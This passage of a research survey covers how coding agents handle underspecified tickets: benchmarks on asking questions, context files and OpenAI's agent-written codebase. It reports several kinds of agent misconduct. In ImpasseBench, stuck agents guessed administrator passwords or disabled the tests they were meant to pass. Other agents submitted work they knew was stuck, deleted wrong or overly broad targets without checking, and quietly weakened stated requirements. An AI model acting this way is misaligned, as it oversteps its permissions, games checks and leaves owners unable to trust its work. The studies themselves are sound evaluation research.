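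The formula doesn't distinguish gaps that an agent would notice from gaps that the code fills with a wrong answer. It would give a priority of 1 to both the retired library and an unspecified output file name. But an agent can detect that it is guessing when it has to invent a file name, whereas the customers page looks like good evidence for using the library.

Pu and colleagues then tested the scores by running agents on the shortened requests. They called a gap "outcome-critical" if the agent never succeeded without the missing piece, "divergent" if results varied, and "benign" if it always succeeded. They discarded requests that shortening had turned into a different but valid task, as when "find users aged 18 to 34" becomes "find all users".

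Their final set has 285 incomplete requests, including 100 from SWE-Bench Pro. The average share of tasks that a model solved in at least one of three attempts fell from 91 to 73 per cent on the SWE-Bench Pro requests, and from 96 to 44 per cent on another 100 from a benchmark of general tool use. The researchers chose a milder mix of gaps for the coding tasks, so the smaller drop doesn't prove that code is easier to complete from a poor description.

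On SWE-Bench Pro, the four models solved between 57 and 64 per cent of tasks when the missing piece concerned the goal, and between 78 and 91 per cent when it concerned an input, such as the name or location of a file. An agent can often search the repository to find a file that nobody named, but searching helps less in working out what somebody wanted.

A gap in the specification may stop one model but not another. On the outcome-critical SWE-Bench Pro requests, GPT-5.2 solved none without help, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved 45 per cent. This result supports Yao and colleagues' argument in the TestJack study that underspecification depends on the reader. Sonnet may have inferred more from the code, though some of these public projects may also have been in its training data.

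Two experiments disagree on whether vague wording does more harm than missing information. In Pu and colleagues' test on about 230 workplace requests, Gemini 3 Flash solved 29.6 per cent when a detail was missing and 19.2 per cent when a phrase such as "the file" replaced it. They suggest that vague wording leads the model to make confident assumptions, whereas a deletion may make the gap obvious. Huang and colleagues found the reverse on AM-Bench, where missing information lowered success more than ambiguous information in all three categories. But the experiments removed different amounts of information. Pu and colleagues changed one or two details, while Huang and colleagues tried to remove every trace of the missing information from both the request and the tool descriptions.

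### Acting on the wrong thing

Coding agents also do operations work (running and maintaining live software), where mistakes can be hard to undo. *Coding Agents Are Guessing* (Ji, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) introduces UnderSpecBench, a benchmark of 69 kinds of operations task, such as deleting old branches or rolling back a release. Each task has 32 versions that share the same environment but word the request differently, with four levels of clarity about the action, four levels of precision about its target, and two levels of possible damage. Five combinations of agent and model worked through the resulting 2,208 requests without having to ask permission for each step.

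A program compared the system's state before and after each run. It recorded a wrong target if the agent changed something other than the intended object, and excess scope if the agent did something broader or more destructive than necessary. Depending on the combination, 55.8 to 67.8 per cent of the runs in which the agent acted contained at least one of these errors. Of all runs, including those in which the agent did nothing, 27.0 to 46.3 per cent did.

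Results depended most on how clearly the request identified its target. When the request identified a single object, 67.9 per cent of the runs in which the agent acted were fully correct. That share was 8.6 per cent when the request used a phrase that fitted several objects, such as "the old one". Agents usually chose a plausible candidate and went ahead without checking. Vagueness about what to do to the target mattered less, lowering the correct share from 50.9 to 29.4 per cent.

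Agents acted almost as often when a mistake would have spread to a shared or live system (64.0 per cent of runs) as when it would have stayed contained (65.5 per cent). A sensible colleague who wasn't sure which database to delete would be much more careful if one of them belonged to customers. The experiment had only two levels of possible damage and signalled them through wording, so it may have understated the agents' caution, but the result was similar for all five combinations.

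The agents asked more questions as the target became less clear, but not consistently more as the possible damage increased. This fits the pattern in AM-Bench. If a user asks an agent to delete "the old one" and there are three old branches, the agent has an obvious question to ask. Greater possible damage makes an answer more valuable but doesn't help the agent work out what to ask.

Current systems may have lower error rates, because Ji and colleagues used Claude Haiku 4.5, Codex-5.1-mini and DeepSeek V4, and stronger models are now available. The benchmark also counts only one action per task as safe, so it can penalise a reasonable alternative.

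### Two agents and one description

A missing detail can cause further trouble when several agents share a job, because each may fill the gap differently. In *The Specification Gap*, Chacón Sartori (2026) gave pairs of agents 51 tasks that each required a Python class, which is a set of data and the functions that work on it. Each agent wrote half of the functions without seeing the other's work, and a program joined the halves. The descriptions ranged from full explanations with examples to little more than the functions' names. The table shows the average share of tests that the combined code passed.

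| Description | One agent | Two agents |
|---|---|---|
| Full explanations and examples | 88.6% | 58.2% |
| Explanations without examples | 77.8% | 43.0% |
| Simplified explanations | 66.0% | 36.5% |
| Names and inputs only | 55.8% | 24.6% |

In a typical failure, one agent stored records as a list and the other expected a dictionary, which stores each record under a key. If the word "list" appeared in the description, both agents tended to use a list. If the description was only "Publish positions", each agent used its own default structure.

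Chacón Sartori built those preferences into the experiment by telling one agent to prefer lists and the other to prefer dictionaries. He also showed the single agent the code that sets up the class's data but hid it from the pairs. In a follow-up where every agent saw that code, the average gap between one agent and two was 15.7 points, about half its original size. The paired agents still had opposing instructions, so the follow-up can't show how often agents would clash without them.

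He then had another agent merge pairs of halves that agents had written from the barest descriptions. The merged code passed 52.7 per cent of tests when the merging agent had the same bare description, and 88.9 per cent when it had the full one, about as many as a single agent's code. Adding a list of the conflicts between the halves didn't help with the bare description, and slightly lowered the pass rate with the full one. Chacón Sartori concludes that the specification is what coordinates the agents. A simpler explanation for the higher pass rate is that an agent with the full description could rewrite the class on its own. In either case, an agent can't tell which of two pieces of code matches what the owner wanted just from knowing that they disagree.

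### Requirements that agents set aside

Agents sometimes break requirements they have been given. One way to tell whether an agent is ignoring a rule or doesn't know it is to state the rule and see whether the behaviour changes. In *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits*, Lim and Neo (2026) added a written ban on an unwanted behaviour. Two of three models stopped, and the third continued.

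Wang and Zhang studied a subtler kind of disregard, which they call specification satisficing, after the economist Herbert Simon's term for settling on an option that is good enough. An agent does this when it considers a choice that meets a stated requirement but commits to one that doesn't, for a reason the task description doesn't support. If the agent never considered the correct choice, the error is an ordinary mistake.

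The record-repair task described earlier, in which an agent overwrote fields it was supposed to preserve, is an example of this. The agent's first plan was correct, but it dropped that plan because some fields would have lost their original error messages. The task didn't ask it to keep those messages, so in effect the agent weakened a stated requirement to meet one it had added. It described the replacement plan as "arguably not 'preserving', but likely acceptable".

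To reveal such choices, Wang and Zhang interrupted agents just before they started writing code. Posing as the task's maintainers, the researchers told each agent that they might revise the description and asked where it had decided to handle a requirement differently. Of the 113 tasks in the DeepSWE benchmark, GPT-5.6 Luna reported satisficing in 61 and DeepSeek V4 Flash in 105. The reasons fell into four groups.

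| The agent's reason | GPT-5.6 Luna | DeepSeek V4 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| The requirement can have another meaning | 36 | 77 |
| Some of the cases it covers won't arise | 22 | 95 |
| A weaker version is good enough | 19 | 32 |
| It conflicts with another requirement | 13 | 23 |

These numbers probably overstate how often the final code would have broken a requirement. They include choices the agent was still undecided about, and nobody checked each one against the finished program. Language models also sorted the reports, and a person reviewed only the cases where the models disagreed.

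A second stage of the method, which Wang and Zhang call SatisFix, tells the agent that the maintainers did not send the message and won't change the description. The agent then has to check each reported choice against the description before it writes the code. This raised GPT-5.6 Luna's average pass rate from 44.3 to 50.2 per cent. Three existing methods, which ask a model to review and correct its own work, added at most two points. In the record-repair task, the agent had weakened the requirement because it saw a conflict between preserving the fields and keeping the error messages. After the second stage, it found a way to do both.

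Wang and Zhang think the false message works because an agent that has accepted a choice doesn't treat it as a mistake to report, whereas an agent advising the maintainers has a reason to mention it. When they asked the same question without giving the agent that role, the pass rate fell from 49.6 to 43.4 per cent, the same as with no intervention. That is a difference of seven tasks in a single run, so the explanation needs more testing. The method seemed to lower the pass rate on tasks where DeepSeek V4 Flash reported three or more such choices. It passed 44.4 per cent of those tasks, compared with 54.2 per cent without the intervention, perhaps because its whole plan depended on the choices it was reconsidering.

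SatisFix can correct only departures from what the description states. An agent that checked a plan to use commas or the retired library against the invoice ticket would find no conflict, because the ticket doesn't mention separators or libraries.

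## Can agents notice what is missing and ask?

A developer working on the invoice ticket could learn about the semicolons by asking the account manager. To do the same, an agent has to notice that the ticket doesn't specify the separator and judge correctly whether the code does. If the code doesn't, the agent has to ask a question that somebody can answer, and then write an export that follows the answer. Most benchmarks report only whether the final code passed, but some recent ones measure these steps separately.

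### Omissions in design proposals

Large open-source projects often discuss a major change in writing before anyone builds it. A contributor posts a design proposal, often called a request for comments (RFC), and the maintainers criticise it until they agree on a final version. *SLR-Eval* (2026) uses 58 of these discussions, from seven projects including Linux, Python and Kubernetes, to test whether agents can find the same faults as the maintainers. An agent receives the first draft, the code from that time and the project's earlier RFCs, then lists faults and suggests revisions. Language models compare its list with criteria taken from the discussions, 1,726 in total.

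Omissions accounted for 58.0 per cent of the faults that the experts had raised. On average, the 23 agents in the study satisfied 22.8 per cent of the criteria for omissions, a lower share than for ambiguities, inconsistencies or designs that wouldn't work. An agent can check a statement in the draft against the code, but it can't do that with something the draft leaves out. For example, one Kubernetes proposal let an application divide its programs into several groups, and the programs in each group had to start together. The draft didn't specify whether one group could start if there was no room for another. A reader has to imagine that situation to notice the omission.

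The best agent, Claude Opus 5.5 at its highest effort setting, scored 0.447 out of 1, and 35.6 per cent of the criteria were not met by any agent. A score of 1 means matching the combined judgement of about 15 reviewers for each proposal, so these results don't show that agents are worse than the average maintainer. Agents also get no credit for finding a genuine omission that the reviewers overlooked.

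Agents did especially badly on scope, rationale and high-level decisions, where they satisfied 11.1 per cent of the criteria. They spent 36 to 65 per cent of their actions inspecting code and only 6 to 16 per cent on earlier proposals and discussions, which often record why a project rejected an alternative. More reading might help, though nobody has tested that here. Agents were also better at spotting faults than at fixing them. When they correctly identified a fault, they satisfied only 47 per cent of the criteria for fixing it. Some of those criteria probably record choices the maintainers made during the discussion, which an agent could only have guessed.

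### Whether agents ask at all

The agents in *SLR-Eval* were told to look for faults, but an agent given an ordinary ticket is told to write code. *Ambig-SWE* (Vijayvargiya, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) tested whether such an agent would stop and ask. A language model shortened the 500 issues in SWE-bench Verified, removing details such as error messages and code samples. Another model played the person who had reported the issue. It answered only from the original text, and if the answer wasn't there, it replied that it didn't have the information.

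In one experiment, each agent received either the full or the shortened version of an issue. Ideally it would ask about every shortened issue and none of the full ones. When told only that it could ask if something was unclear, Claude Sonnet 4 asked no questions about 44 per cent of the shortened issues. When told that questions were critical to success, it asked no questions about 18 per cent of the shortened issues, and it asked about only 3 per cent of the full ones.

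Encouraging other models to ask questions worked less well. Qwen 3 Coder, which fixes issues about as well as Sonnet 4, never asked a question under any instructions. Llama 3.1 70B, when told to make sure it had all the necessary information, asked questions on 91 per cent of the shortened issues and 95 per cent of the full ones, so its questions didn't indicate whether anything was missing.

In another experiment, the instructions required the models to ask questions. Sonnet 4 then solved 89 per cent as many issues as it did with full descriptions, while DeepSeek-V2 reached 59 per cent and Llama 54 per cent. A capable model could therefore recover most of its lost performance if it was required to ask. These models date from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones may need less instruction to ask. But the shortened issues contained fewer technical details than the vague issues people actually write,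 which should have made the gaps easier to notice.

### Gaps that appear during the work

Unlike a shortened issue, the invoice ticket doesn't look incomplete from the start, and a developer might think of the separator only after opening the code that writes the file. Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues (2026) built 300 tasks with gaps of this kind for *HIL-BENCH (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*. Half are code changes from SWE-Bench Pro and half are SQL database queries. Annotators planted three to five gaps in each task by removing details, making them ambiguous or adding contradictions. For instance, one code task no longer specified the value a program should use when it failed to read its input.

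The missing answers were only in a hidden list. Agents had a tool for asking a human questions, but a language model played the human and compared each question with the list. The tool returned the answer if the question was about one of the planted gaps, and "irrelevant question" otherwise. The table shows the share of tasks that each model solved in at least one of three attempts, first with all the missing information supplied and then with only the tool. It also shows the share of planted gaps that the model's questions resolved.

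| Model | SQL, full information | SQL, asking | SQL gaps resolved | Code, full information | Code, asking | Code gaps resolved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 86.0% | 5.3% | 14.0% | 67.3% | 2.0% | 23.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 86.0% | 17.3% | 22.7% | 67.3% | 1.3% | 27.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 88.7% | 35.3% | 59.2% | 84.7% | 5.3% | 36.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 90.7% | 39.3% | 61.2% | 69.1% | 9.4% | 34.6% |

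Missed gaps are enough to explain the very low scores on code. Claude Opus 4.6 resolved 34.6 per cent of the gaps in the code tasks, which contain 3.55 each on average. If it resolved each gap independently, it would resolve all of a task's gaps in about 2.3 per cent of attempts (0.346^3.55 ≈ 0.023), and at least once in three attempts on about 7 per cent of tasks. This is close to the 9.4 per cent it actually solved.

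Agents often had to start work before they could see a gap. When Claude Opus 4.6 received only the description of each SQL task and could not inspect the database, the share of gaps it resolved fell from 61 to 11 per cent. Gaps in code were harder to recognise than gaps in SQL tasks. Trinh and colleagues suggest that this is because agents know so much general engineering practice that they always have a plausible default. By contrast, they suggest, a query about "quick pit stops" in a racing database clearly requires someone to define "quick". The same explanation would fit the billing program, since commas are a normal way to separate the columns of a CSV file.

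An agent could find every gap by asking about everything, so Trinh and colleagues also score the quality of the questions. Precision is the share of questions that target a planted gap, and recall is the share of gaps that the questions resolve. The score, Ask-F1, is their harmonic mean:

Ask-F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Suppose a task has five gaps and an agent asks 50 questions, four of which each resolve a different gap. Its recall is 4/5, or 80 per cent, and its precision is 4/50, or 8 per cent. Ask-F1 is then 2 × 0.08 × 0.8 / 0.88, or 14.5 per cent, whereas the ordinary average of the two would be 44 per cent. The formula treats all gaps as equally important and all questions as equally burdensome. This suits a benchmark better than a company, where a developer would gladly answer several unnecessary questions to avoid sending the largest customer a file it can't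 open.

The pass rates don't show how often agents would fail on everyday tickets, because the researchers chose tasks that agents could rarely solve without asking. They kept a task only if their reference models passed it at most 5 per cent of the time without the tool and at least one model did well with the answers supplied. A normal backlog also includes tickets with harmless gaps or no gaps.

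Models also seem able to learn to ask good questions. The researchers trained Qwen3 32B, a fairly small model, on 120 tasks. It earned 0.3 points for each question about a planted gap and lost 0.1 for each irrelevant or repeated one, with a further reward at the end for the share of gaps it had found. On other tasks, the trained model asked better questions and solved more problems. Training on SQL tasks alone also improved its questions about code, and training on code improved its questions about SQL, so the model had learned more than a list of things to ask about databases.

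The newest models do far better. In December 2026, Muse Wonder 1.0 led Scale Labs' *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, the public leaderboard for these tasks, with 79.7 per cent, followed by Claude Fable 5.2 with 77.3, while GPT-6 Astra had 65.3. Some of the improvement since April may come from a change in the test, because Claude Opus 4.6 scores 38.3 on the leaderboard but averaged about 24 across the two halves in the original results. Even so, Fable 5.2 scores twice as high as Opus 4.6 on the same leaderboard. The claim that no leading model can tell when to ask was fair in April but is now out of date, at least for gaps that somebody has planted.

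Coding skill alone still doesn't guarantee a high score on HiL-Bench. Claude Opus 5 scores 57.0 on it, although Scale Labs lists the model at 99.4 per cent on the second version of SWE-Bench Pro, which tests coding without these planted gaps.

### Agents that know they are stuck

An agent may recognise a problem and still not ask for help. In 45 per cent of the failures that Trinh and colleagues attributed to poor alignment with the task, Claude Opus 4.6 noted in its reasoning that it was stuck but submitted its work anyway.

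Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing When to Stop*, studied this behaviour with ImpasseBench, a set of 102 repair tasks in which they broke the agent's working environment in various ways. In one case, the folder with the faulty code was read-only and belonged to the system's administrator. An agent could find out within a few steps that it couldn't edit the code or change the permissions, so only a person with more access could help. The researchers marked the step at which each agent had seen enough to know this, and counted what it did afterwards.

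When a task needed outside help, agents gathered enough evidence to stop in 98.6 per cent of runs, on average by about the eighth step. They then made another 39 tool calls on average, and 34.0 per cent of runs continued to the 80-step limit, even though the agents could have submitted their work and marked it as unverified. Some tried to guess administrator passwords or disabled the tests they were supposed to pass. Every unsafe action detected in these runs came after the agent had enough evidence to stop.

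Adding a tool for handing the problem to a human, with instructions on when to use it, cut the share of runs that reached the limit to 6.7 per cent. The share of runs with unsafe requests after that point fell from 3.89 to 0.68 per cent. Much of this persistence therefore came from how the researchers had set up the agents, and a company could fix it without a new model. However, GPT-5.6 Terra sometimes handed over problems that would have cleared up on a retry, and only 74.1 per cent of the handover reports gave the recipient enough to act on. Nearly all described the obstacle, but many didn't say what the agent had already changed or tested.

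An agent gets an error message when it tries to open a locked folder, but no warning when it leaves cancelled invoices out of the export. The program still runs and produces a file, so the agent doesn't use its tool for contacting a human.

### Which questions are worth asking

An agent that finds a gap should first check whether it can fill it itself. In Ambig-SWE, the Claude Sonnet models explored the code first and asked only about what they couldn't find there. Sonnet 4 asked roughly four questions per issue and Qwen 3 Coder roughly six, but they got similar amounts of information. Qwen sometimes asked which files to change, then searched for them even after getting the answer.

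Vijayvargiya, Viswanathan and Neubig (2026) looked more closely at what agents should ask. They removed different kinds of information from SWE-bench issues and ran an agent on 700 of the altered issues. Its success rate fell from 43.8 to 23.7 per cent. They estimated that details of the error, such as a message or a record of where the program crashed, contributed most to success, on average nearly twice as much as guidance on how to write the fix and three times as much as the expected behaviour. The ranking is tentative because the margins of error overlap. It also comes largely from bug reports, whereas a request for a new feature, such as an export, has no error message to ask for.

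The researchers also compared questions that the person reporting an issue could probably answer with those they couldn't. Good questions were about things a user can see or copy, such as a version number or a screenshot. Questions about the program's internal state usually didn't get a useful answer. Agents gained little from asking more questions, since the extra ones were less likely to be answerable.

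The researchers used these findings to train a small model to write questions for a separate coding agent. They compared the small model with GPT-5 on 250 incomplete issues.

| Source of questions | Issues solved | Questions per issue |
|---|---|---|
| No questions | 22.4% | none |
| GPT-5 | 35.6% | 5.1 |
| Small trained model | 36.8% | 3.0 |
| Full issue supplied | 41.6% | none |

The small model matched GPT-5 while asking 41 per cent fewer questions; its lead of 1.2 points amounts to three issues. When the researchers stopped rewarding answerable questions in training, the success rate dropped to 24.4 per cent, hardly better than asking nothing. They think the unanswerable questions did harm by filling the agent's context with useless material.

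*CONTRA* (2026) selects questions by their effect on the program. For each candidate question, the system generates programs based on different answers, runs them and checks whether they behave differently. If they don't, it discards the question as not worth a person's time. On a set of programming problems, this method chose questions better than Claude Code and OpenHands with the same underlying model. It would probably keep the question about cancelled invoices, because including them changes the file. But it could easily discard a question about which library to use, since both libraries produce the same file unless a customer's name has an accent.

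### Using the answers

In SWE-INTERACT, Raghavendra and colleagues tested how well agents use requirements that arrive gradually. They took 75 tasks from existing benchmarks and had a simulated user open each one with a vague request. After each round, the simulated user inspected the agent's files and added or corrected requirements, usually one at a time, until the agent had received all of them. The same tests graded the final code whether the agent got the requirements gradually or all at once.

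Claude Opus 4.8 solved 50.7 per cent of the tasks with the full description and 26.7 per cent through conversation. GPT-5.5's success rate fell from 48.0 to 24.7 per cent, and its average cost per task rose from $2.78 to $9.84. The strongest models were fairly good at working out what the user wanted. Their opening plans covered much of the eventual goal, and by the end their code addressed over 90 per cent of the separate goals on average.

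A language model labelled the causes of 287 failures. About a third were technical bugs, another third were requirements that the agent had received but never implemented, and about 14 per cent were misunderstandings and bad assumptions. These figures include failures that would have happened without the conversation. The best models already failed about half the tasks when given a full description, and bugs must have caused many of those failures. Forgotten requirements are therefore a more likely explanation for the drop than bugs. A harness that kept a running list of everything the user had asked for might help, and would be much easier to build than an agent that was better at inferring what people intend.

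In *SWE-Clar* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026), the agent first questions a simulated client, with no set limit, and then writes the software without further help. The 100 tasks are based on real jobs from the freelance site Upwork, each of which had paid at least $4,000. The jobs are new projects, so the agent has less existing code to learn from than with an ordinary ticket. GPT-6 Astra did best, passing every test on 67 per cent of the tasks.

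The researchers used two smaller models to measure how much asking questions helps. GPT-5.6 Luna completed 6 per cent of the tasks with no client to ask, 49 per cent after asking questions and 75 per cent with the complete requirements. Asking therefore closed 62.3 per cent of the gap between having no client and having the complete requirements. The corresponding rates for GLM-5.3 Flash were 5, 39 and 71 per cent, so asking closed 51.5 per cent of its gap.

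Li and colleagues also tested what the agents had understood by questioning a separate copy of each one after its talk with the client. Across the nine models, the agents gave wrong answers about 2.8 to 6.4 per cent of the requirements that the client had fully explained. In another 6.1 to 7.8 per cent of all cases, the agent could explain the requirement correctly but its code failed the test. Such errors are rare for any single requirement, but a task has about five requirements and fails if any one of them does. These errors don't account for most of the shortfall in the two smaller models, which lost more by ending the conversation without learning everything they needed.

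### Simulated users already know the answer

Every simulated user in these experiments received the specification in advance, which removes much of the difficulty of asking a real person. Ambig-SWE gave its simulated users the original issue, HiL-Bench gave its question tool a list of answers, and SWE-Clar gave its clients the complete requirements.

A real person may not know the answer. The account manager can explain the semicolons but has probably never heard of the retired library, so an agent has to work out whom to ask. Shekkizhar, Jwalapuram and colleagues (2026), in *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?*, studied a related problem in teams of agents, using more than 2,500 runs in which each agent held information that the others lacked. Agents could look up their colleagues in a directory, but whether they contacted one depended mostly on whether the task said who had the missing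 document. Tickets rarely say who has the information they leave out.

People also give wrong answers, because they misremember or rush. In SWE-Clar, a second model checked each of the client's replies for accuracy before the agent saw it. Nobody does this for real clients, so the agent would have to check the replies itself, for example by comparing what a developer says about the customers page with the code. Shekkizhar and colleagues never saw an agent check another agent's factual claim against a source. Agents may trust people more or less than they trust other agents, but there is little reason to assume that they would catch a person's wrong answer.

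Simulated users are also usually more patient than real ones. Raghavendra and colleagues cite warnings from several studies that such users are too cooperative and make agents look better than they are. In their comparison, Claude Opus 4.8 solved 29.3 per cent of tasks with a plain simulated user who explained things when asked, and 22.7 per cent with one modelled on the terse, demanding developers in the SWE-chat logs. Simulation can also make agents look worse than they are. About 12 per cent of the failure labels in SWE-INTERACT were for requirements that the simulated user never mentioned.

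The biggest difference is that a real person may still be deciding what they want. If an agent asked the head of finance about cancelled invoices, it might be the first to raise the matter. She could give one answer, look at the finished file and then change her mind. Li and colleagues found such changes in the conversations between real clients and freelancers, and used each client's final wording as the fixed requirement for the task. In conversations where requirements emerged after the initial request, an average of 69.2 per cent of those requirements came up in the first quarter. The rest came later, when an agent that does all its asking at the start might already have finished.

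Fixed answers also affect what agents learn from training. Vijayvargiya, Viswanathan and Neubig counted a question as answerable only if the original issue contained the answer, and Trinh and colleagues deducted points for any question outside their list. Asking whether to include cancelled invoices would count as a mistake under either rule if nobody had considered them when writing the ticket. An agent trained this way may get better at asking for facts already written down, but become less likely to raise questions that nobody has considered.

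## Can the missing knowledge be written down or inferred from the repository?

If an agent can't be relied on to ask the right colleague, the team can write down what that colleague knows. For example, someone on the billing team could add "Don't use the old CSV library, because it garbles accented names" to a file that every agent reads. Many teams now keep such files, and researchers have tested how much they help. Other researchers have tried having agents infer requirements from the code and its history, so that people don't have to write them down.

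### A product with no handwritten code

OpenAI has gone unusually far in putting a team's knowledge into files. In late August 2025, three of its engineers started a product in an empty repository and decided to write no code by hand. Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, wrote everything, including the tests and documentation. Lopopolo (2026) reports in *Harness engineering* that five months later the repository held about a million lines, and the team, by then seven engineers, had merged roughly 1,500 pull requests. Hundreds of people at OpenAI had used the product. Lopopolo estimates that the work took a tenth of the time it would have taken by hand, but there was no hand-built version for comparison.

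Progress was slow at first, which Lopopolo blames on an underspecified environment, not the model. Codex had no access to design decisions the engineers had made in a chat thread, just as an employee who joined three months later would be unaware of them. The team therefore moved such decisions into the repository. Plans for complex work included a log of progress and decisions, and the team kept these plans afterwards so that later agents could look up what had been agreed.

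At first the team put its guidance into one large context file, a text file usually called AGENTS.md or CLAUDE.md that the harness gives the agent at the start of every session. The file took up room that the agent needed for the task and the code, so the agent missed important constraints or concentrated on the wrong ones. It marked so many things as important that the label was no longer useful. Outdated rules stayed in the file, and a program couldn't easily find them in one long text.

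The team replaced it with a file of about 100 lines that works like a table of contents for a folder of documents. Programs check that these documents are current and link to one another. Another agent regularly looks for passages that no longer match the code and proposes corrections.

This arrangement works only if agents open the documents. *Markdown Is Not a Firewall* (2026) cites an experiment by Yang, He and Zhou in which agents given no reminder opened a project's policy on AI contributions in 12 of 347 runs. Agents may be more likely to open a design document relevant to their task, but they could still miss a rule in a linked file.

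### Turning a reviewer's objection into a check

Documents alone didn't keep the code consistent, so the team had Codex write linters, which are programs that check source code against rules. Each part of the product has a fixed series of code layers, from data types to the user interface. Layers may depend on one another in only one direction, and a linter rejects any change that breaks this rule. Other linters enforce naming conventions and limits on file size. The error messages include instructions for fixing the fault, so an agent that breaks a rule immediately learns what to fix, even if it never read the documents.

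When a reviewer objected to something or a user reported a bug, the team recorded the lesson in the documentation. If that wasn't enough, it turned the lesson into a check. For example, a reviewer on the billing team who noticed the retired library could have an agent write a linter that rejects any new use of it, though someone still has to recognise the mistake first.

Enforcing rules with checks seems to work better than stating them in text. *Markdown Is Not a Firewall* reports that ContextCov, a tool that turns the rules in AGENTS.md into checks outside the model, reached 88.3 per cent compliance, compared with 67.0 per cent when the same rules were only in the prompt. The paper also describes an analysis by McMillan of 1,650 Claude Code sessions, in which the odds of compliance fell as the agent wrote more functions. A linter, by contrast, applies a rule equally strictly throughout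 a session.

But many rules can't become checks on the code. Voria, Kashiwa and colleagues (2026), in *Do They Do as They Are Told?*, extracted 14,902 candidate instructions from 621 versions of context files. At most 44 per cent explicitly required a concrete action that would leave a visible trace in the agent's changes. "Run the linter" is a clear instruction, for example, but the finished files don't show whether the agent ran it. The researchers obtained working scripts to check 4,123 of the instructions, or 28 per cent.

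They then ran these scripts on commits that agents had made in real projects. Agents followed the instructions more often than not, with a sharp split between instructions they always followed and those they never did. Some of this split must come from small numbers, because about a quarter of the instructions applied to only one commit, so their compliance rate could only be 0 or 100 per cent. The study also had no comparison without the context file, so it can't show how often the agents would have done the same thing anyway.

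### What the engineers still did

OpenAI's engineers decided what to work on, turned users' feedback into acceptance criteria (the conditions a change has to meet) and validated the results. They could review pull requests but didn't have to, because agents did most of the reviewing. Lopopolo writes that Codex can now take a new feature from a single prompt to a merged change, and involves a person only when the work requires judgement. On such a team, a person would still write the criterion for whether the invoice export includes cancelled invoices.

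The engineers also had the advantage of starting with an empty repository. They inherited no code from people who had since left, and no customer depended on an unintended detail of its file format. But Codex copied patterns that were already in the code, including poor ones, and for a time the engineers spent every Friday cleaning up. They later wrote down the principles they wanted the code to follow and had agents look for violations and propose small corrections. Lopopolo says the team doesn't yet know how the design of such a codebase will hold up over years. He also warns against expecting the same results elsewhere without a similar investment.

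A week later, Birgitta Böckeler, an engineer at the consultancy Thoughtworks, commented on the project in *Harness Engineering* (2026). She points out that OpenAI has an interest in people believing that AI can maintain code. She also found that the measures all served the code's internal quality, and she found no account of how the team verified what the product does. Lopopolo does describe Codex operating the product, reproducing bugs and recording videos of its fixes. But a video of the invoice export would show a file with commas in it, which looks fine to anyone who doesn't know about the customer's spreadsheet.

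Böckeler doubts that adding this machinery to an older codebase would always be worth the effort. She compares it to running an analysis tool for the first time on code that has never had one, and being overwhelmed by alerts. Agents could quickly write the linters for the billing program, but deciding which of the old patterns are mistakes would be slow and would require the people whose knowledge the company was trying to replace.

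### What teams put in context files

Few teams go as far as OpenAI's, but many keep a context file. *What Open-Source Projects Tell Their Coding Agents* (Zarzycki, 2026) found AGENTS.md or CLAUDE.md in 26.3 per cent of 22,854 popular, active GitHub repositories checked in October 2026. The median set of instructions was 818 words long. On average, about half the statements were rules and 30 per cent described the project. The rules were most often about code conventions, building the program and how the agent should work, although the models that sorted them by topic often disagreed with a human reviewer.

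Most of the instructions (74.0 per cent) gave no reason, and only 10.8 per cent of the repositories cited an incident or other evidence for any of their rules. Without a reason, an agent can obey a rule but can't judge where it applies. If an agent knew that the old library was banned because it garbled accented names, it could tell that the library would be safe for a file containing only numbers. Naur counted such reasons as part of a program's theory.

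A third of the instruction sets showed signs of coming partly from a generator, another tool, shared text or an AI system. An agent that writes a context file by reading the repository may save later agents some searching, but it can't add what the account manager knows about the semicolons, because the repository doesn't contain it.

### Do context files help?

Controlled experiments have so far found little benefit from context files. *Evaluating AGENTS.md* (Gloaguen, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues, 2026) tested four agents on 138 tasks from 12 lesser-known Python projects. Context files written by the projects' developers raised the average success rate by 2.4 per cent, and files generated by the agents lowered it by 2 per cent, but either change could be due to chance. On these tasks, the generated files also raised costs by 23 per cent, and the developers' files raised them by up to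 19 per cent.

The agents did pay attention to the context files. They used uv, a tool for managing Python packages, 1.6 times per task on average when a file mentioned it, and almost never otherwise. With the files, they also ran more tests and read more code, which explains much of the extra cost. But overviews of the repository didn't help them reach the relevant files sooner. Gloaguen and colleagues recommend limiting context files to what the repository doesn't already explain, such as unusual conventions.

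*Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?* (Khatri, 2026) compared three ways of supplying context on tasks from three Python projects. Claude Code attempted 15 tasks and Codex 17, three times each. The table shows the share of attempts that passed the tests.

| Context | Claude Code | Codex |
|---|---|---|
| None | 53.3% | 58.8% |
| Whole context file in the prompt | 55.6% | 56.9% |
| Documents to consult when needed | 55.6% | 52.9% |

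These differences could easily be due to chance. The experiment was so small that it would have missed even a 30-point improvement 43 per cent of the time. Khatri looked at the attempts that had come closest to passing and concluded that the agents had lacked skill, not knowledge. In one case, the agent built all of a difficult optimisation but introduced a bug that no context file would have prevented.

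In one project, the context file's warning that the full test suite takes more than 20 minutes did visibly change how an agent worked. With the file in its prompt, Claude Code ran the full suite 2.4 times per attempt instead of 3.7, and finished in about a quarter less time. Khatri noticed this only after the experiment, and the evidence comes from five tasks, but the warning is the sort of thing a colleague would tell a newcomer. The result may also help explain why studies disagree about how context files affect running time, since some files steer an agent away from slow tests and others ask for more testing. Voria and colleagues cite a study by Lulla and colleagues in which context files were associated with a 28.6 per cent reduction in running time.

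Neither experiment shows whether a context file can stand in for a colleague when the ticket leaves something out. Gloaguen and colleagues had a model rewrite the task descriptions because many originals were too vague to test. Khatri gave agents the description from the finished pull request, whose author may already have known the solution. The prompts therefore already contained much of the missing knowledge. Both experiments also graded the work only by tests, and an agent would rarely score higher on those for heeding a warning about something like the retired library. A better experiment would start from the original tickets and have maintainers judge the results.

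### Writing the specification first

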